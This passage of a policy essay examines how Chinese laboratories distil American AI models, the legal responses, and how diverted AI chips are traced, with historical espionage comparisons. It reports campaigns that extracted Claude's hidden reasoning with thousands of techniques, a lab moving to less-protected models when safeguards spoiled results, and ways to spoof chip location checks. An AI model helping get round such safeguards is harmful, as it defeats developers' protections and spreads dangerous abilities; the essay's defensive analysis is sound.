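Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models did as well as ordinary models that had used several times as much compute in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. On MATH, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much, probably because the test is narrow. Evidence from broader sets of tests is thin. Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its method. Human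 judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation can be equivalent to multiplying a laboratory's compute several times. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute might then perform as if it had three or four tenths, which would still leave it well behind.

### What answers cannot teach

The strongest models now learn much of their skill by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as making a broken program pass its tests, and a checker marks the result. Training then makes the steps that led to success more likely. The model has to make these attempts itself, because the aim is to find out which of its habits work, and a rival's solution may start with a step the model would never have taken. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing power, so the laboratory needs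 plenty of chips however many answers it has collected.

Copied answers mainly help a model start learning from its own successes. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. If training on a rival's answers first raises the rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten attempts.

Laboratories have other ways to get started, which is the best argument that people have oversold distillation. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has many mathematicians and programmers who could do the same. A laboratory can also let its model make many attempts, keep the good ones and train on those. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It learned to reason, though its writing was harder to read. On this view, cutting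 Chinese laboratories off from American models would make their work slower and more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

The argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check the answer. A simple program can't assess the quality of a legal memo, so a laboratory may want a stronger model to grade it. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using Claude to judge its models' work and write tasks for them, and Alibaba of using it to help build practice environments. If the accusations are true, American models also helped with the reinforcement learning that copied answers cannot replace.

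Lambert concludes that distillation is useful but not crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve in the later stages of training. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Chinese companies have published advances of their own, including DeepSeek's methods for using less memory on long texts, and they would not have learned those from a closed model's answers.

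Distillation is probably more valuable to a company that is short of chips. The rival's hardware produces the answers, so a laboratory that has money but can't buy enough GPUs can use the rival's service as a source of compute. Lambert thinks getting into a forbidden service is far easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls, since a laboratory still needs advanced chips to use the answers it collects. Both can be right, because the controls make distillation more attractive but also limit what a company can do with it.

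Anthropic's other concern is safety. In its experiments, distilling a frontier model could help another model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over.

### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

American AI companies have rarely enforced the terms that forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. According to Interconnects, American academics and small developers worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, until it became clear that nobody was enforcing them. Enforcement against a Chinese laboratory would be harder, especially if the laboratory had bought access only through a reseller.

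Copyright is not much help either. American law protects only work by human authors, so an answer that Claude wrote by itself probably has no copyright. A Chinese laboratory could also argue fair use, as Anthropic did when authors sued it for training on their books. In June 2025 a California judge ruled in that case that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use.

Trade secret law does not protect an answer that any customer can buy, but it might protect a model's hidden reasoning. The law lets people discover a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring one. A laboratory that lied about its identity would therefore be in a weaker position than an honest customer. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that there is no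 clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property.

Fraud is the simplest charge, because paying with a stolen card or using a stolen access key is a crime whatever the thief does with the answers. Prosecutors would have to show that the laboratory knew how its reseller operated, which may be difficult when the two are independent. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and hid the connection behind a shell company. If that is true, MiniMax could hardly claim to be an innocent customer, although running a disguised reseller does not prove that it stole anyone's card.

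### The charge of hypocrisy

In an article, Fudan University accuses the United States of a double standard, since Western researchers have also trained models on the output of other companies' models. In 2023 Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, and Berkeley trained Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. The article's other example, the Cursor coding tool built on Kimi K2.5, is weaker because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use. Elon Musk's company xAI is a better example, because OpenAI says Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI models' output to train xAI's models.

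American laboratories also trained their models on enormous amounts of text without asking the people who wrote it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit in which authors accused it of downloading some 7 million pirated books. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February, Musk asked sarcastically how anyone dared steal what the company had stolen from human programmers.

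The book case suggests a sensible way to judge distillation. The judge treated the training and the piracy separately, accepting that the training could be lawful while letting the writers pursue their claims over the piracy. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers is not very different from what American companies have done with other people's writing. Stolen cards, false identities and the secret forwarding of customers' data are much harder to defend, as the pirated books were. The word "theft" fits the use of a stolen access key much better than the training.

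### Defences

American companies try to spot distillers by their behaviour. A single request for a data analysis looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared such information since the spring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

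Banning accounts has not achieved much so far. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek also rose steeply between February and September. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but there is no sign that the February accusations deterred anyone. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, including those who seem to be in China, Russia or Iran.

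Efforts to protect the reasoning have had mixed results. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began blocking new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. It has given no figures for the effect.

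Strong safeguards can also lead distillers to switch to a competitor's model. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its employees considered less well protected.

The agencies also recommend making the answers less useful. A company could vary their style, shorten the reasoning, add a little random noise or switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model without saying so. This may be more effective than a ban, because the distiller would not know it needs a new account. But The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

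None of these measures stops a laboratory from buying conversations that legitimate users had with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did. Refusing to sell access to the model is the surest protection. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. Lambert suggests that companies could keep their best models inside their own products. However, he expects no leading laboratory to stop selling developers direct access soon, because those sales are too important to the business.

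### Proposed laws

Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted when Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which is meant to prevent the extraction of key technical features from closed American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memorandum to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

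The memorandum says distillation can be legitimate, so Congress would have to decide which kinds to ban. A broad ban on training with answers from another company's model would also apply to American universities and start-ups. A ban limited to answers obtained by fraud would add little to existing criminal law, but it could give the government a basis for sanctions against companies it cannot bring to court. The State Department could try the 2023 act it used against Linwei Ding's company, but that act covers only trade secrets, so officials would first have to decide that a model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret.

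## How diverted chips are traced and smugglers punished

The companies that sell the chips are responsible for most of the checks meant to stop smugglers. BIS, the export control agency, visits a small share of buyers after delivery, and the Justice Department prosecutes the smugglers investigators find. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to strengthen these checks within about a year and rate each by how hard it would be to evade. They base the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

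### Checks before the sale

BIS tells exporters to look for warning signs, such as an order that doesn't suit the buyer's business or equipment that wouldn't work at the stated address. Exporters also compare the buyer's name with the government's lists of restricted companies. In risky cases, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to ask for the names of the buyer's owners and directors and the data centre's address, then search company registers for hidden links to restricted firms. Software can do much of this search.

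Such a check would stop careless smugglers. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Florida company, Janford Realtor, that allegedly exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips. Prosecutors say the company had never completed a property deal. A seller might have stopped the scheme by asking why an estate agent needed hundreds of data-centre chips.

A more patient smuggler can set up a company with a plausible business and owners who aren't on any list, and the software will find nothing if its data is out of date. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate customer checks as only moderately effective. The checks also depend on the seller's honesty, and in the Super Micro case, senior people at the seller allegedly told the false customer what to order.

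### Shipping records

An auditor can pick some chips at random and check that the licence, invoice, carrier's receipt and warehouse intake log all list the same quantities, parties and destination. A mismatch can expose a diversion, and a forged export permit application exposed the one in Keelung.

However, people can forge every document in the chain, and the trail usually stops when a foreign reseller takes over. In the case against Greg Lui in Los Angeles, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid when the servers left the United States. Avellar and Grunewald give this method their lowest rating and consider it most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

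### Visits after delivery

In an end-use check, an inspector visits the declared site and compares the equipment with the export records. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team carried out a similar inspection in Southeast Asia in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were the same non-working replicas later shown to Commerce Department inspectors (Fortune, 2026). At $300,000 to $400,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $630 million to $840 million.

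An inspector who switches machines on doesn't have to test them all. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector switches on *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If only a tenth of the 2,107 servers had been fake, switching on 22 would have had about a 90% chance of revealing it. If all of them had been fake, switching on one would have been enough. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend looking for tampered labels and checking the identity of whoever shows the inspectors around.

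Inspectors can still miss servers that the buyer never declared, or that are moved the day after a visit. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. China's government can also delay or refuse an American inspection. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on a warning list if a government blocks a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days.

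Video inspections are cheaper than site visits. A staff member carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor abroad chooses which rack to open. The auditor's unpredictable choices make it harder to pass off a recording as live video, but software can now alter live video too, so Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections below site visits.

Random return requests have been rated highly effective, though nobody uses them for chips yet. BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this should not disrupt them much. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The embassy would need staff who could recognise a counterfeit, and BIS would need a register of who owns each chip.

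### An agency with a dozen officers abroad

BIS is responsible for all American exports with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to chemicals. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not fully close the gap in its resources.

In 2024 the agency had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Officers and visiting agents completed around 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a total that includes all types of products and all countries.

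Nvidia billed customers outside the United States about $69 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, a rough measure of the value of chips exported. BIS's whole budget for 2025 was about 0.28% of that amount. Nvidia's total revenue then grew by about 65% in a year, while BIS's budget grew by 23%. Megaspeed alone had imported Nvidia hardware worth ten times the $450 million that BIS would receive in 2027.

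A larger budget would help, but hiring and training inspectors takes years. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such system exists yet. An auditor who depends on exporters for business has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to re-inspect some sites itself.

### Tips

A warehouse worker or accountant may notice a fraud that no document reveals. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would offer such people 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that the act would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and would bar employers from punishing staff for reporting.

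A $300 million fine against a large company would earn the informant at least $30 million. Informing on a shell company with no assets would earn little, because the government would have no fine to share. The scheme would therefore probably work better for exposing wrongdoing inside established chip and server companies than among the small traders who supply Iran. Anyone who shares in a smuggler's profits also has a good reason to keep quiet.

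### Investigations and penalties

A tip or a failed inspection is rarely enough for a conviction. Investigators also collect bank transfers, messages and camera recordings, and persuade one conspirator to help convict the others. Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, agreed to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask.

Much of the evidence and many of the suspects are abroad. A judge excluded key evidence in one of the five American cases that EconoTimes examined. Cases also take a long time. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly left for China in the spring of 2025, and prosecutors announced charges ten months later. A buyer could have finished a three-month training run on them half a year before the charges.

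Deliberately violating the export control law or the law behind the Iran embargo carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Without proving a crime, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Its most severe measure against a company is a denial order, which bars the company from taking part in any trade in goods under US export controls.

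Actual penalties are usually much lower. In 2023 a judge sentenced Kambiz Attar Kashani to 30 months in prison for using companies in the Emirates to send American electronics and software to Iran's central bank. The same year, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei without licences. The penalty was about a quarter of the sales, although BIS estimated that it was more than twice the profit. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million.

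The Chinese telecoms company ZTE received a much harsher punishment for supplying Iran. In 2017 it agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. A year later BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and imposed a denial order. ZTE depended on American parts and had to stop most of its business within weeks. The government lifted the order only after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion. A denial order is a much stronger deterrent to a company like ZTE or Super Micro than to a broker who can register a new company the next day.

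### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A chip could also report roughly where it is. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, which it can use to sign messages. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, which anyone can check.

To locate a chip, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot play back an old reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the time covers the journey in both directions. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

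200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. It rules out a forbidden place only if it arrives sooner than a reply from there could. The table gives this time limit for some pairs of places, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Landmark | Forbidden place | Distance (km) | Reply must take less than (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
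| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 | 26 |
| Bangkok | Southern edge of China's Yunnan province | 830 | 8.3 |
| Dubai | Tehran | 1,220 | 12.2 |
| Dubai | Bandar Abbas, on Iran's coast | 240 | 2.4 |

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because cables rarely run straight, equipment along the route adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, long enough that it could be in Shenzhen. Taking many measurements and keeping the shortest helps, and so does putting landmarks close to the data centres.

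A smuggler can slow the replies and blame the network. Speeding them up is harder, but radio links and hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. With these, a 10-millisecond reply could come from a chip almost 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the times directly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of a chip's secret key as the main security problem. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would respond in place of the chip in China. Copying a key out of a modern chip is difficult, but a state could probably justify the expense for thousands of chips.

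The method also works only when the chip is installed and connected, so it would have revealed nothing about Megaspeed's chips during the months they sat in boxes. A smuggled chip that never goes online will never report a location in China. BIS would learn only that the chip had stopped responding, and only if it kept a register of the chips that should respond. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia.

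Even so, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, and it is cheap. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 40 servers with eight H100s each.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It was optional when the company first described it in 2025, which Tom's Hardware noted would limit its value against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a reseller with customers in Malaysia who would gladly install it if it helped them get chips approved.

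Nvidia estimates a chip's location using data sent by a small program on the customer's server and the delay of the connection, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Megaspeed alone may have bought.

The signed identity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Nvidia's product description. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 or H200 but cannot confirm its identity in this way, although researchers have shown in a prototype that delay-based checks can work on the H100. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement and has not explained exactly how it will establish locations in an audit. A front company could also avoid the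 requirement by posing as an ordinary business that wants servers for its own use.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill that Congress has yet to pass, would legally require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the act in May 2025, and two months later the White House's AI plan also called for using location features on chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A House committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill included it.

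The Commerce Department could choose a weaker method than signal delay, since Eastland reports that inventory monitoring would also satisfy the act. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that their products had reached a forbidden user, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This would give sellers less reason to avoid finding out where their chips go.

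### Chips that limit their own use

Location checks detect smuggling after it has happened, but a chip could also be built to stop working for an unauthorised owner. In one proposal, the chip would start with an allowance of computation and stop when that ran out, unless the owner had obtained a new signed licence.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI hardware, on a scale from ready to speculative, and describes three ways to count a chip's work:

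- **Counters already on the chip.** An H100 already records how many operations it performs. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.
- **Small locks spread across the chip.** Each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A thief would have to defeat many locks, but could get at each of them physically.
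- **A separate guard processor.** This would sit with the AI chip in a sealed case and watch everything that goes in and out. It is easier to protect, but if it fails, so does the whole system, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research and has no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guard processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Neither approach would affect chips that smugglers have already delivered.

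### Objections from Nvidia and China

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and Nvidia argued that hackers could find it too. This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch, which an enemy could use to shut down hospitals or banks that rely on the chips. It is much weaker against a delay check, which only requires the chip to sign a number, and Nvidia now offers software that does more than that.

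China raised similar concerns. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Beijing has an interest in discouraging purchases of American chips and little reason to help the United States catch smugglers. But buyers in friendly countries may also worry that Washington could monitor their computers or switch them off, and some could turn to Huawei. For now Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in many of these markets, though switching will become easier if its production grows.

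Privacy is a reasonable concern too. Fleet Intelligence records power consumption, errors and how heavily the chips are used, which could reveal a lot about a customer's business. Nvidia replies that the program on the customer's server cannot change anything and that anyone can read its source code. A government that only wanted to know a chip's location could collect much less data. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check might reveal only the chip's general area.

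An industry group that includes Nvidia also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is much weaker now that Nvidia requires some customers to use its own tracking software.

### Two servers for Iran or 10,000 chips for China

Most of these methods work better against large shipments. Suppose BIS kept a register of a million exported chips and each year asked for 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to be returned. If smugglers had taken 10,000 to China, at least one request would almost certainly fail. If Iran had obtained sixteen, enough for two servers, the chance that BIS would ask for any of them in a given year would be about 1.6%.

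| Method | One or two servers for Iran | Thousands of chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Useful, since some of Iran's fronts had little or no trading history | Useful, but a large buyer can afford a more convincing front |
| Site visits | Inspectors rarely have time for small buyers | Useful if they switch machines on |
| Return requests | Very unlikely to pick the right chip | Very likely to find a missing one |
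| Signal delay | May show that a chip has gone silent, but not where it went | Many chips falling silent at one site would justify a visit |
| Licences built into the chip | Would work on a single chip, but not ready | Would also work, but a state could spend more on defeating them |

Signal delay is a particularly difficult way to detect chips diverted to Iran because the country is so close to Dubai. A chip in Dubai must respond to a local landmark server within 2.4 milliseconds to show that it is not across the Gulf in Bandar Abbas. A good connection within the city can be that fast, but a poor one may not be. An Iranian military laboratory would also have good reason to keep its servers off the internet.

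Customer checks, tips and financial records, like those in the case against Jamshid Ghomi, are therefore more promising against Iran's buyers. If Iran wanted thousands of chips, it would need a large data centre and would face many of the same risks of detection as China's smugglers.

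## How much of the gap theft has closed

The best measurement of how much theft can help a country that has fallen behind comes from East Germany, because its spies kept a database. Nobody outside China has comparable records of Chinese theft, so estimates of its effect on AI rely on benchmark scores and much inference.

### East Germany's spies

Between 1968 and 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to estimate what the spying was worth. They sorted the items into 16 branches of industry by the keywords Stasi staff had attached. For each branch they calculated total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They tested whether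 the branches that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster, allowing for patenting and for how far behind each branch started.

A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have spied hardest where East Germany was already falling behind. The two economists therefore also made an estimate using only the information they would expect from informants in place by 1970, before later priorities could influence recruitment. Another estimate used the drop in information when a productive informant stopped reporting, probably often because of retirement or a lost job. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison.

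*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, by Glitz and Meyersson, estimates that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to the paper's 2017 draft, West German industry was almost three times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Together, these figures imply that spying raised East Germany's productivity from about 30% of the West German level to about 35%. The draft's estimate of the effect was about half as large, so the figure depends a lot on the statistical model.

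About two thirds of the items that could be matched to an industry concerned computers and electronics. West German productivity in this industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, so East Germany lost ground despite an enormous spying effort. The draft estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying. This may overstate the benefit of spying, because the calculation treats stolen information as equally useful in every industry, while other results in the same draft suggest it was less useful in industries that were far behind.

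Most of the stolen material was of little use. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and these few items seem to have produced most of the gains. Even so, the spying brought in far more than it cost. The draft estimates the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service reported an annual operating budget of a few tens of millions.

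Less visibly, the theft harmed East Germany's own research. Branches that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Georgia Tech notes that the historian Kristie Macrakis, who had studied the same archives, considered the programme ultimately a failure. In her example of the one-megabit memory chip, the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples in 1986 and received material in 1988, but by then, in her view, espionage had reached its limits in advanced computing. Meyersson calls spying a way to keep up but, as quoted by OODA Loop, "not a strategy to become a world leader."

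However, patent counts may exaggerate the damage. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or were restructured. Those in fields that had received more stolen knowledge were more likely to find new employers and keep inventing. They had apparently learned something of lasting value from the stolen knowledge, even if they patented less at the time.

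### The Soviet copies of IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to base its main family of computers, Ryad, on the American IBM 360. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) dates the turn away from domestic designs to a 1967 resolution. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* (Holland, 1974) gives December 1969 as the official date for the IBM-style family, but reports that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the plan about five years earlier.

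Copying IBM gave the Soviet bloc a proven computer design with plenty of existing software. One East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble. But by the mid-1970s the bloc was still about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The agency expected that the bloc's machines in the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would have roughly doubled the lag.

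The CIA explained that the Soviets needed more than a design. Their microelectronics were poor, parts arrived unreliably, and customers got little help with maintenance or software. IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, had helped Soviet engineers more than captured IBM machines had. By adopting IBM's architecture, the bloc had also committed itself to following IBM's choices in its future computers.

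Cappiello argues that the decision crippled a talented branch of Soviet science, and quotes a former deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Nobody can test that claim, because we can't observe what would have happened if the Soviet Union had kept its own designs. Cappiello concedes that domestic computing was unlikely to catch up either. The lag would have grown whether the copying was a mistake or a sensible response to a weak industry.

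### Whether modern technology is harder to copy

Political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli think theft has become less useful over time. Before the First World War, Germany managed to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite having far better access to foreign information than Germany had. Their paper *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* attributes this to the growing complexity of weapons, which means imitation no longer saves much time or money. Their later article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), gives the example of jet engines. Even a 0.1% chance of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine, and a stolen blueprint doesn't enable a factory to manufacture engines that precisely.

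Robert Farley, who also studies military technology, replied in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that legal barriers hold imitators back too. Export controls stop companies and third countries from sharing technology voluntarily, and intellectual property law probably limits China's access to parts of the industrial base it would need. He also objected that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy technology it can't copy. Farley is right that legal barriers matter, but his explanation and the Gillis' support each other. Complexity makes certain machines and suppliers indispensable, and export controls can then block access to them.

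The Gillis' argument fits AI hardware well. A lithography machine has to work with extreme precision, so Chinese engineers may be unable to reproduce one even after taking it apart. The argument fits AI models poorly, because a copy of a weights file is identical to the original. A model that makes slightly more mistakes than its rival is also still useful, whereas a fighter engine that fails slightly more often may kill the pilot.

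### Absorptive capacity

Economists use the term "absorptive capacity" for the skills, suppliers and equipment that a country needs to use knowledge from outside. In the East German data, stolen information narrowed the gap about six times as much in the quarter of cases closest to West German productivity as in the third quarter. It had no clear effect in the quarter furthest behind. Ordinary research, by contrast, tends to bring larger returns in industries far from the frontier. Perhaps engineers need experience of making something similar to recognise what is useful in a stolen file.

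China's weapons industry is another example. In testimony published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, James Lewis attributed the industry's progress to foreign technology, some of it obtained by spying, combined with much better factories at home.

China's leading AI laboratories are well equipped to use methods developed elsewhere. They employ researchers who could have developed many of these methods themselves, and they run the experiments needed to adapt a method to their own models. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need to do their own research despite any copying. Stolen training code would be far less useful in Iran, which has little compute and few laboratories.

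### The gap with China since 2023

China's lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, but it ranged from four months to 14, according to Epoch AI. SCSP has read approximate scores off a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, and added a later comparison. The table shows the difference between the best American and Chinese scores.

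| Date | US lead in index points | Context |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 | GPT-4 had been out for six months |
| January 2025 | about 3 | DeepSeek released R1 |
| November 2025 | about 9 | Google released Gemini 3 Pro |
| Summer 2026 | 5 | Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3 |

Nearly all the catching up happened in the sixteen months before R1's release. The gap then tripled in 2025 and shrank again in 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

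In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in months soon after Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. Kimi K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in early February and early March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same method gives only 1.2 to 1.6 months on a different index that puts more weight on coding and on tasks a model carries out by itself.

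These figures measure how long ago the United States was where China is now. A government may care more about how long China will need to reach today's American frontier. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scaling01 projects a lag of 11 months based on the overall Chinese trend and just under nine months based on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories. This lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the American trend on Epoch AI's index is steeper.

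Kimi K3's strong position did not last long, as new American models had widened the gap again by late November.

### Why tests can flatter the follower

A developer can look competitive by choosing its tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Of the 35, 24 concerned images or tasks the model carries out by itself. Moonshot included no tests of hacking, biology or long documents, and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot left out, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

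Models also score higher on public tests when they have seen similar questions in training. The blogger gleech compared results on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, the American mathematics competition. The later questions were new to most of the models, and human contestants found them no harder. Chinese models lost 21% of their score on average and Western models 10%.

This is weak evidence. If the two groups were equally good at new questions, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about one time in eleven. Two other teams tested different sets of models, and one found a much smaller difference while the other found almost none. The blogger still guesses that the real gap is about 12 months, partly because Chinese models seem less reliable on long tasks.

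Distillation can produce the same illusion, since a student model may learn to answer the kind of question found on tests without learning the related facts. OpenAI's small models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, often do worse when a task requires a lot of knowledge. Most benchmarks also ignore how much computing power a model uses. If a Chinese model has to generate three times as much text to reach the same answer, it gets the same score but ties up more chips, which Chinese companies are short of.

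American laboratories also choose favourable tests, and some Chinese models do very well in blind comparisons by ordinary users. But Chinese laboratories have more to gain from appearing to have caught up, and American laboratories often don't release their best models. Both suggest that the true gap is somewhat larger than the measured one.

### Where the catch-up came from

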